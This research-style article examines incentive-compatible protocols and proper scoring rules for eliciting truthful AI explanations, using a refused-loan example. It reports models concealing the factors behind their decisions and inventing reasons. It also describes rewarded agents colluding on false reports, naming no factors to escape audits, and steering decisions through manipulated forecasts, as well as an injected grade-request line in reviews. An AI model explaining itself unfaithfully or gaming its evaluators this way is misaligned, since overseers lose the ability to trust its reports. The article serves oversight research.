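# Incentive-compatible protocols for eliciting and combining model explanations

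## What are these protocols, and why might a model explain itself falsely?

When an AI model makes a decision, that model, copies of it or other models can each offer an explanation. In a protocol for eliciting and combining these explanations, some models propose explanations, others attack or check them, and a formula converts the result into a reward for each participant. The protocol is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is a best strategy for every participant, given stated assumptions about what the others do. Economists trace the concept to Leonid Hurwicz and use it to design auctions, insurance contracts and other arrangements in which people with relevant information might gain by misreporting it.

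AI models raise the same difficulty. A person who receives a model's decision can seldom follow the computation behind it, so they have to rely on statements about it. Those statements come from systems trained to earn rewards.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on mortgage applications. An applicant who earns 40,000 a year asks to borrow 200,000, and the model rejects the application. A proposer, which may be the same model or a copy of it, gives the applicant's low income as the reason. A critic, another model, gives the postcode as the reason. An auditor can change only the postcode, rerun the lender's model, and see whether it approves the application.

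The dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether the refusal was right, which depends on the applicant's finances and the lender's rules. Later events can't settle this, because an applicant who never gets the loan can't repay it or default on it. The second is what made the model refuse, which is a fact about the model whether or not its decision was good.

An explanation is any statement offered as the reason for a model's decision. It can be a justification, which explains why the decision is correct, for example that this lender never lends five times an applicant's income. It can also be a causal account, which explains what in the input or the model produced the decision, and which is faithful if it is true. "Income was too low" justifies a refusal if the loan exceeds the lender's limit, but as a causal account it is false, or at least leaves out something essential, if the model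 would have approved the same income from another postcode. The critic's claim about the postcode may be entirely faithful and still not be a good reason to refuse anyone.

Even the result of the auditor's rerun can be misread. If the model refuses anyone with a low income and, separately, anyone from certain postcodes, and this applicant meets both conditions, changing either field alone leaves the refusal in place. Each factor then looks irrelevant, though each was enough by itself to cause the refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines explanations of denied requests, derives the general result that when several reasons each suffice for a decision, no single one is necessary.

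### From reports to rewards

The proposer, critic and auditor all supply material to a judge, a person or model that reads it and returns a verdict or a probability. In the loan case, the proposer submits its answer with a rationale, the text or evidence that supports it. The critic reads both and submits an objection with its own rationale. The auditor checks only selected claims because every rerun takes resources. The judge then gives a probability, say 0.8, that the postcode decided the refusal, and a scoring formula turns that number into rewards.

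Which explanations a protocol rewards depends on what the judge has to decide. A judge who rules only on whether the refusal was right will reward a good justification even when the postcode produced the decision. Most of the theory has this limit. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which experts report a belief and a rationale to a supervisor, and rewards each expert by how much its report improves the supervisor's forecast. The experts explain beliefs about an outcome in the world, so the guarantee covers whether an answer is right but not why a model gave it.

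Debate is the best-known arrangement of these roles. Two agents argue for opposing answers before a judge who is usually less informed than they are, and the agent whose side the judge picks receives the reward. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. This comparison shows the effect of adding an opponent, since the judge hears a capable and possibly misleading advocate in both conditions. Debates in this literature are nearly always about which answer is correct. To hold a debate about the cause of the refusal, a designer would set one agent to argue "income" and the other "postcode", and would need something like the auditor's rerun to learn which side was true.

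### What a reward does to a model

In economics the reward is money, and the theory assumes a participant who understands the rules, prefers more money to less and picks the report with the highest expected payment. A language model receives no money. In reinforcement learning, a training program samples explanations from the model, computes a reward for each and adjusts the model's weights to make explanations like the high-reward ones more probable. The payment formula stays the same, but it now selects among behaviours instead of giving a person a goal. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal locally raises the probability of a behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

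Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) takes the distinction further with the example of a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Each press reinforces whatever computations led to the trash being in the bin, but this process need not produce an AI that wants the button pressed. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods, which strengthen sampled actions in proportion to their scores.

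Even with an incentive guarantee, the proposer in the loan case may not explain itself truthfully. If the judge catches every false account during training, a proposer that tries to tell the truth and one that tries to say what the judge will accept earn identical rewards, so training cannot separate them. Their reports differ only later, when a weaker judge assesses them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general argument that several quite different motivations can fit the same reward equally well. It also points out that many models probably finish training without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried the behaviour. Likewise, if a model never writes that the postcode decided a refusal, a reward for writing it can have no effect. An incentive guarantee therefore describes what training favours, and predicting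 what a particular model will report requires testing that model.

A designer can also state the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five commercial models an explicit choice between truthfully reporting the factors that had influenced an answer and hiding them. The models almost always chose whichever option the audit policy made more profitable. This is good evidence that current models can follow a stated incentive, but much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it has to work out its incentives unaided.

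### Why a rewarded explanation can be false

Writing an explanation costs far less than finding out why a model behaved as it did. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of $25 per million output tokens for the model used as an investigator, so a 200-token explanation would cost half a cent. The investigation itself takes 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts and costs about $1 to $2 per behaviour, though cheaper investigator models cut that by more than 90%. The researchers do not treat the resulting explanations as ground truth, because many are probably wrong in part. They rely only on the measured effect of each edit.

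A judge who cannot run experiments has to go by how the explanation reads. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a language model that was given a borrower's data and estimates of how far each feature had raised or lowered the credit risk score. Its explanation was fluent and "would pass casual review", but it never mentioned the size of the loan, by far the largest influence, and three of its four checkable statements reversed the direction of the evidence. The model made these errors even though its prompt contained the right answer. This is one worked example and gives no error rate.

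Training can encourage false explanations. Developers commonly tune models against a reward model, a second network that scores responses as a human rater might. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, found that this step can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model scores the appropriateness of the explanation as well as the quality of the answer. For example, "the postcode decided it" reads like an admission of discrimination. A reward model that penalises such admissions scores "income was too low" higher, whatever caused the refusal. Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model separate evidence of what had influenced the answer, and misleading explanations became less common in controlled settings.

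In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models leave out what influenced them, using a test similar to the auditor's on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion, then compared the model's decisions and written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between versions, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a factor. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when refusing the loan and as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving it. Another language model counted the citations. It matched human annotators in 84% of a sample, and its errors were mostly finding citations that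 people did not, so actual disclosure may be even rarer. Disclosure also varied considerably between models, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioning demographic factors far more readily than the others.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a case even closer to the postcode dispute. They gave each of 8,373 real US mortgage applications to four small open models twice, once with data for its actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with data for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications with the neighbourhood data swapped.

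The stated reasons also changed with the neighbourhood. Among applications that Llama-3.1-8B denied in both versions, it cited collateral more often for the minority neighbourhood, although the ratio of loan to property value was identical. A finance-tuned model cited credit history more often for the minority neighbourhood, although the prompt contained no credit information. Part of the mismatch comes from the form, because the models had to choose from nine standard reason codes, none of which refers to the neighbourhood. The closest they could get to a faithful answer was "Other", but that does not explain why the finance-tuned model invented credit problems.

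These results concern only causal accounts, which can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for all 18 models, achieving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers, which were themselves language models, to the wrong prediction. A reader who has only the text has no obvious way to identify those cases.

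### Truth as one equilibrium among several

Another problem is that when rewards depend on what other agents report, truthful reporting may be only one of several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Many incentive guarantees, including the one in *Tell Me Why*, establish only that truthful reporting is an equilibrium and don't rule out others.

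Suppose two agents, A and B, both report on the refused loan, and the postcode decided it. The judge cannot rerun the model, so each agent receives 2 points if the reports agree and nothing if they differ. Discovering the role of the postcode takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point. Low income is the obvious guess and takes no effort.

| | B reports the postcode (true) | B reports low income (false) |
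|---|---|---|
| **A reports the postcode (true)** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 0 |
| **A reports low income (false)** | A gets 0, B gets −1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is truthful, A earns 1 by telling the truth and 0 by guessing, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. If B guesses, A earns 2 by guessing and loses 1 by telling the truth, so guessing is also an equilibrium, and both earn more in it. If A believes B is truthful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 2p − 1 from telling the truth and 2 − 2p from guessing, so A does better by telling the truth only when p exceeds three quarters.

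The numbers are invented, but the same pattern occurs in peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps to predict other agents' reports. In the original method, according to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), untruthful equilibria often pay more than the truthful one. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that learning agents tend to drift towards all giving the same uninformative answer when private evidence comes in many grades, the report allows only two, and the payment rewards plain agreement. People do not reliably find the truthful equilibrium either. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants answered truthfully more often for a fixed payment than for a peer-prediction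 payment.

Suppose the auditor reruns the model in a fraction q of cases, never errs, and fines each false report F points. Two guessers then expect 2 − qF points each, while an agent that switches to the truth still gets −1, so joint guessing is no longer an equilibrium once qF exceeds 3. With a fine of 10 points, auditing a little over 30% of cases is enough. Truth is then a dominant strategy, which is stronger than an equilibrium because truth is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

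That calculation assumes a fixed audit rate. In the game that Rohit Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the auditor has incentives too. Heavy penalties deter false answers, so auditing stops being worthwhile, and once audits become rare, the model benefits from answering falsely again. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but gradual training does not generally converge to it. The audit rate may also depend on the model's reports. Zhang and colleagues proved that when an auditor uses its budget to check the factors a model names as important, the model can do better by naming none, even under a scoring formula that would otherwise reward truthful reports.

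## What do proper scoring rules guarantee about truthful reporting?

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards an agent based on the probability it reported for an event and whether the event happened. Meteorologists began developing such rules in the 1950s to compare weather forecasts and to give forecasters a reason to state what they believed. In the loan case, the formula that turns the judge's 0.8 into rewards would be a scoring rule, and it could also score a forecast from the proposer or the critic.

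Every scoring rule needs an outcome that somebody eventually observes. No such outcome shows whether the refusal was right, but an auditor can partly test what caused it by rerunning the lender's model with a different postcode and seeing whether it approves. An agent can forecast that result beforehand, and a scoring rule can reward an honest forecast. The theory therefore applies both to whether a decision was right and to what caused it, wherever a suitable outcome exists.

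### Two rules that make honesty the best report

Suppose an agent believes that the rerun will end in approval with probability p, and reports r. Write S(r, 1) for its score if the model approves and S(r, 0) for its score if the model refuses. The agent's expected score is

p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The zero-one rule is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a score of 1 if the agent assigned the actual outcome the higher probability, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a belief of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 for any report above one half, so the rule gives it no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.99.

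The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. The expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r changes is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p. The expected score therefore rises until r = p and then falls, so the rule is strictly proper. Developers already use this rule to train language models. The usual training loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

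Glenn Brier's rule of 1950 charges a penalty of (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The agent can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too.

The table below compares four possible reports from someone who believes the event has a probability of 0.7. The last column uses a linear score, which equals r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't.

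| Report | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The linear score encourages exaggeration, even though it gives a higher score to an agent that put more probability on what happened. Its expected value here is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1, so an agent that is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty. The last row also shows a practical difference between the two proper rules. The penalty for a false claim of certainty is 1 under Brier's rule and infinite under the logarithmic rule, so a designer who must cap what any agent can lose needs a bounded rule.

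### The general form

These two rules belong to an infinite family. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the description of this family from John McCarthy's 1956 result for events with finitely many outcomes to the complete version by Gneiting and Raftery. In 1971, Leonard Savage gave the form now named after him.

Let G(p) be the expected score of an agent that has belief p and reports it. Leaving aside some technical conditions at 0 and 1, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and

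S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r),  S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of G at r. To see why, fix a report r and let the belief p vary. The expected score of that report is then a straight line in p, and the two formulas make it G(r) + G′(r)(p − r), the tangent to G at r. A convex curve never drops below its tangents. An agent with belief p therefore gets G(p) from honesty and no more than that from any other report. The argument also runs backwards: under a proper rule, G(p) is the highest of all these lines at each p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

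If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of the entropy. For Brier's rule, with losses counted as negative scores, G(p) is −p(1 − p). The zero-one rule's curve consists of two straight segments that meet at one half, so the rule gives reports of 0.7 and 0.99 the same score.

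All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they can rank imperfect reports differently. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compare forecasts of 0.9 and 0.51 for an event with a true probability of 0.7. Brier's rule favours 0.51 on average, while another strictly proper rule, the spherical score, favours 0.9. A designer who uses scores to decide which model explains better therefore has to choose which kind of error matters more.

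### Paying for improvements

If twenty agents forecast the same rerun and each receives its own score, the sponsor pays twenty times for what may be the same information. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market scoring rule that avoids this. The sponsor posts a starting forecast r₀, and agents then change the forecast one at a time. When the outcome x is known, the agent that moved the forecast from rₜ₋₁ to rₜ receives

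S(rₜ, x) − S(rₜ₋₁, x).

An agent can't change the forecast it inherits, so the subtracted term doesn't affect its choice. If it reports only once, it still does best by reporting its belief. It can guarantee a payment of zero by leaving the inherited forecast unchanged, and it expects a profit whenever it disagrees with that forecast.

When the sponsor adds up the payments, the score of each intermediate forecast appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is S(r_T, x) − S(r₀, x), where r_T is the last forecast.

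| Change in the forecast | Payment if the model approves | Payment if the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A moves it from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| B moves it from 0.7 to 0.6 | −0.154 | 0.288 |
| C moves it from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.288 | −0.693 |
| Total, from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.470 | −0.916 |

A logarithmic score is never above zero, so a sponsor that starts with a forecast of 0.5 can lose at most ln 2, or about 0.693, however many agents take part. For other starting forecasts, the maximum loss is −ln of the probability the sponsor gave to the actual outcome. If the starting forecast is the sponsor's own belief, Hanson shows that the maximum expected loss is the entropy of that belief. Srinivasan and colleagues' mechanism uses the same principle to pay experts.

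Truthful reporting is less secure when an agent can report more than once. Suppose A believes 0.7 but moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2. B treats this as evidence, adds a hunch that A knows to be worthless, and moves the forecast to 0.1. A then moves it to 0.7. Under the logarithmic rule, A expects to score 0.53 from the two moves, compared with 0.08 from reporting honestly at the start. A's extra gain comes from B's expected loss. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, identify three conditions that are necessary and sufficient for truthful behaviour in these markets, and judge them hard to satisfy in practice. They also design markets that do not need these conditions, but the sponsor's worst-case loss is larger.

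### What the score leaves out

A scoring rule scores only an agent's forecast, not the rationale given for it. Suppose two agents each give a 0.7 probability that the rerun will end in approval. One writes that the model penalises the postcode, and the other writes that the model misread a field next to it. Both receive the same score, even if one of the rationales is invented. Writing a rationale also takes extra effort, so agents need a separate incentive to supply one, as Srinivasan and colleagues note. A designer can make some of the text scorable by converting it into answers on a list of points, as Wu and Hartline (2024) do in *Elicitation GPT*.

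Even honest forecasts can mislead if the person asking for them asks about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager who must keep an old software system or deploy a new one. An expert honestly reports that the old system has a 70% chance of meeting its target and the new one 75%, so the manager deploys the new system. But the manager never asked how bad the failures would be. The new system has a 20% chance of a major failure, compared with 5% for the old one, and the manager would have kept the old system if they had known this.

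Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can, in every case, strictly reward a single agent for naming the outcomes that matter. When no distinction matters, the rule would have to give its highest score to an agent that draws none. An agent could then get that score every time by drawing none, and the manager would never learn which distinctions were missing. Using two agents solves this problem. The first proposes a list of outcomes, and the second may split any of them further. Both score higher for simpler lists, but if a split changes the manager's decision, the second agent gains and the first loses. In equilibrium, the first names the simplest list for which no further detail would change the decision, and the second repeats it. The result assumes that the agents share the same beliefs and know how the manager decides.

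### Small penalties and unpaid effort

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief, but small deviations barely change that score. Under Brier's rule, misreporting a probability by d raises the expected loss by d². An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.75 therefore loses an extra 0.0025 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the loss from an honest report is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Comparing the two reports on the same events removes much of this noise, but it still takes about 1,300 events for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A model in training can therefore keep exaggerating by five percentage points for a long time before the reward corrects it. Multiplying all the scores by a constant increases the penalty and the noise in the same proportion.

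An agent can report truthfully without having gathered evidence. Suppose that the model is equally likely to approve or refuse, and that the agent receives 1 dollar minus the Brier penalty. If the agent doesn't check, it truthfully reports 0.5 and receives 75 cents. If it reruns the model first, it receives the full dollar. Rerunning therefore earns it an extra 25 cents, which isn't worthwhile if a rerun costs 40 cents. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) makes the general point that any proper rule elicits a belief the agent has already formed, but not every proper rule makes it worth gathering evidence.

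The choice of rule matters a lot here. Under the zero-one rule, the same agent expects 50 cents without the rerun and a dollar with it, so the rerun is worth its 40-cent cost. This rule gives a stronger incentive but is not strictly proper. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that standard rules such as the quadratic rule can be very far from the best for inducing effort. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), the smallest budget that induces effort on a single task is 2c/p, where c is the cost of the effort and p is the chance that it reveals the answer. For a 40-cent rerun that is certain to reveal the answer, the budget is 80 cents.

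An agent can often gather evidence in steps and choose when to stop, for example after five tests or fifty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) models this with an expert who pays for each practice flip of a biased coin before forecasting the next flip. It derives an index for each proper rule that measures how large the expert's final error will be, and identifies the rule with the lowest index. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains why a designer need only consider proper rules. For any improper rule, some proper rule pays the agent, at each belief, exactly what its best report would have earned under the improper rule, so the agent has the same incentive to gather information.

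### Outside stakes and prizes for the winner

The proofs assume that the agent cares only about maximizing its expected score. Suppose the lender reconsiders a refusal whenever the forecast reaches 0.8, and the agent values this as much as 0.05 Brier points. If the agent believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so it exaggerates. The designer could prevent this by making the scores more than five times larger, but only if the size of the agent's stake is known. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops rules that keep forecasts truthful when experts have an interest in the decision. For a language model, another part of the training reward can act as the outside stake. In work by Ferreira and colleagues, a reward model favoured appropriate-sounding explanations, which conflicted with the goal of faithful ones.

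Risk aversion also distorts reports. Suppose an agent is paid 1 minus the Brier penalty and its utility is the square root of that payment. If it believes the probability is 0.7, it would report about 0.65, because moderate reports make its payment less uncertain. A designer can remove this distortion by using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize, because every agent prefers a higher chance of the prize, whatever its attitude to risk.

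Awarding the whole prize to the forecaster with the highest score can give forecasters a reason to misreport. Witkowski and colleagues consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 0.95, she wins if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80% even though she believes her report is less accurate. Real contestants reason this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle competition to predict college basketball results, said he had modelled other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

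*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that forecasters can have reason to misreport even in a contest with a large number of events, although organisers often assume that the best strategy is then close to honesty. However, two contestants do become approximately truthful if they are uncertain enough about each other.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition which picks its winner without randomness can be strictly incentive-compatible. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper rule R that gives scores between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

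1/n + (1/n)·(R for i − the average R of the others).

Forecaster i can't control the others' scores, so subtracting them doesn't change the incentive to report truthfully, just as subtracting the previous forecast doesn't in Hanson's market. In the example above, the first forecaster now expects to win with probability 0.505 if she reports 0.8 and 0.494 if she reports 0.95, so honesty is again the better choice, but only slightly. The lottery also picks the better forecaster only slightly more often than chance on a single event. Holding a separate lottery for each of many independent events, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most, makes the best forecaster almost certain to win. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores to get probabilities would bring back the incentive to lie, although it looks simpler.

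### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Most later work makes the same assumption without stating it. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run breaks this assumption, because customers who read it may withdraw their money.

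Suppose the run has a 70% chance if the newspaper forecasts 70%, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the real chance. A forecast of 70% is honest and has an expected Brier loss of 0.210. A forecast of 76.7% raises the real chance to only 71.3%, so it is wrong by more than five points, yet its expected loss is 0.207. The inaccurate forecast scores better because a small error adds only its square to the expected loss, while pushing the event towards certainty lowers that loss in proportion to the push.

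Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, and that under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about averaged 0.10. There may also be more than one honest forecast. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each bring about the probability they state. The expected loss under Brier's rule is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an expert choosing among the three has no reason to prefer the calm outcome to the panic.

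For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event can choose a rule that makes the dishonesty as small as desired, but such a rule penalizes errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation. Another approach changes the training procedure so that each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed and ignores how a different forecast would have changed them. Under suitable conditions, training then settles on a forecast that comes true.

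### Forecasts that decide what anyone observes

The principal, meaning whoever asks for the forecast and acts on it, can also request a separate forecast for each possible action. People's reactions to a forecast then no longer invalidate it, but the agent can influence which action the principal takes. For example, suppose an agent forecasts loan defaults, incurring the Brier penalty on loans the lender makes and no penalty on applications the lender refuses. If it believes an applicant has a 30% chance of default, forecasting 30% leads to a loan and an expected penalty of 0.21. Forecasting 90% leads to a refusal, no penalty, and no evidence that the forecast was wrong.

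Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that the problem remains when every action produces an outcome. In their example, as retold in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the principal takes whichever has the better forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest agent expects a score of −0.693. If the agent instead claims that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the principal takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict, and the agent expects a score of −0.562. The false forecast is never tested, because the principal doesn't take that action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single agent advises a principal who always takes the action that looks best.

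One remedy is to sometimes choose actions at random. The lender could approve a random 5% of the applications it would otherwise refuse and multiply the scores on those loans by 20. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this scaling, which divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so the expected score does not depend on how likely the principal is to take that action. However, this method requires every action to have some chance of being taken, and few people would commit to taking a disastrous one. The principal could instead let the expert choose the action and pay the expert in proportion to the resulting benefit, but that requires a formula for the benefit.

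Hudson proposes asking two agents for forecasts and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the principal towards a predictable action then raises both scores equally, so neither agent gains. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and both agents forecast that action honestly. Honest forecasts for the other actions are neither penalised nor strictly rewarded. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can succeed. The proofs assume that both agents know the true probabilities. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, zero-sum training prevented manipulation even when the two forecasts disagreed, and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

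A forecast about what caused a decision can avoid the trap more easily. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) recommends scoring advice against an external outcome, whether or not anyone follows the advice. The auditor's rerun is such an outcome, because the auditor can carry it out regardless of what the agents said or the lender did. This protection disappears if the agents' reports determine which reruns take place. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the model escaped detection because the auditor tested only the factors that the model had named.

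### Guarantees and their limits

| Situation | What a strictly proper rule guarantees | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| One agent wants the highest expected score and can't affect the outcome | Its true belief is the only best report | Nothing further needed |
| Several agents each report once to a market scoring rule | The same, with a cap on the total cost if the scores have an upper limit | For repeated reports, a market with a larger possible loss |
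| An agent adds a rationale | Nothing about the rationale | A separate reward |
| An agent misreports slightly | A loss that shrinks with the square of the error | Many scored events |
| Evidence is costly | Honesty about whatever the agent already believes | A rule designed to reward effort |
| The agent has a stake in the decision | Nothing once the stake exceeds the penalty | Payments that offset a known stake |
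| Only the top scorer wins | Nothing | A lottery weighted by relative scores |
| The forecast changes the outcome | Nothing in general | A special rule for yes-or-no events, or training that treats outcomes as fixed |
| The forecast decides which outcome anyone observes | Nothing in general | Random choices, two agents with zero-sum scores, or tests chosen independently of the reports |

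## How can an explanation written in words be scored?

A scoring rule compares a probability with an outcome, but an explanation is text. One way to score it is to have a language model convert the text into reports on separate points and compare those with a trusted reference text. Another is to measure whether the explanation helps someone forecast how the model being explained will answer when its input changes. A reference text can cover whether a decision was right or why the model made it, but forecasts of the model's behaviour are evidence only about why.

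### Turning text into reports

Wu and Hartline built ElicitationGPT to grade the reviews that students write of one another's homework, using the instructor's review of the same homework as the reference. To apply the method to the loan case, suppose an auditor has rerun the lender's model on a batch of refused applications and written a reliable account of each refusal. A proposer then explains one of them. Scoring its explanation takes five steps:

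1. A language model reads all the auditor's accounts and lists the points they raise, such as "the postcode affected the decision" or "the model misread a field".
2. For each account, it records which points the account supports and which it contradicts.
3. The program counts how often each point is true across the batch. This frequency is the prior, the probability that someone would give who knew the batch but had not examined this case.
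4. The language model sorts the proposer's explanation in the same way, marking each point as agreement, disagreement or no mention. "No mention" counts as a report of the prior.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the proposer's reports with the auditor's account of this refusal.

For the last step, Wu and Hartline use a V-shaped rule, named after the graph of its expected score. Suppose the postcode affected 20% of the refusals in the batch. The formula that Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* then produces these scores:

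| What the explanation claims | Score if the postcode mattered | Score if it didn't | Expected score without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The postcode mattered | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The postcode didn't matter | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| No mention of the postcode | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A proposer with no evidence has an expected score of 0.5 whatever it writes. One that knows the truth scores 1 in a fifth of cases and 0.625 in the rest, an average of 0.7, so the rule also gives proposers a reason to investigate. A correct claim scores highest when the prior made it unlikely, so repeating the usual reason for a refusal scores little even when it is correct.

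Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper if the language model reads every text correctly and the agent either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. A hedged explanation such as "it was probably the postcode" doesn't fit, because the language model has to classify it as agreement, disagreement or no mention. Lu and colleagues state a weaker condition on the language model, which may misread the agent's reports less than half the time but must read the reference texts correctly. A poor list of points doesn't give agents a reason to lie, but it does mean they are rewarded for the wrong knowledge.

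Wu and Hartline also prove a guarantee that holds however much the language model misreads explanations. An agent that has not examined the case can't expect to score higher than it would by reporting the prior, even if it writes text designed to fool the model. The model sorts the explanation without comparing it with the reference, so any given text becomes a fixed set of reports. For an agent without evidence, the reference is a random draw from the batch, and under a proper scoring rule no fixed set of reports beats the prior on average. An agent that does know the answer might still gain by exploiting a misreading.

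This protection is missing when a language model compares the two texts and gives a grade. Wu and Hartline added a line to students' reviews that asked for a slightly higher score. GPT-4's grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its prompt warned about such tricks.

Tests of ElicitationGPT used 628 reviews from three university classes and ranked the students by average score. The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, which filtered out easy remarks about things like length. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

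| Method | Correlation with the instructor's grades for the reviews | Correlation with overall course grades |
|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT, two main topics | 0.63 to 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| GPT-4 grading directly | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| Instructor's grades for the reviews | – | 0.47 to 0.55 |

ElicitationGPT's scores for the reviews predicted course grades better than the instructor's grades for the reviews did. However, the classes had only 23, 24 and 12 students, so chance could easily produce differences of this size. The method also needs a capable language model. With the older GPT-3.5, the correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.18 in one class and 0.11 in another.

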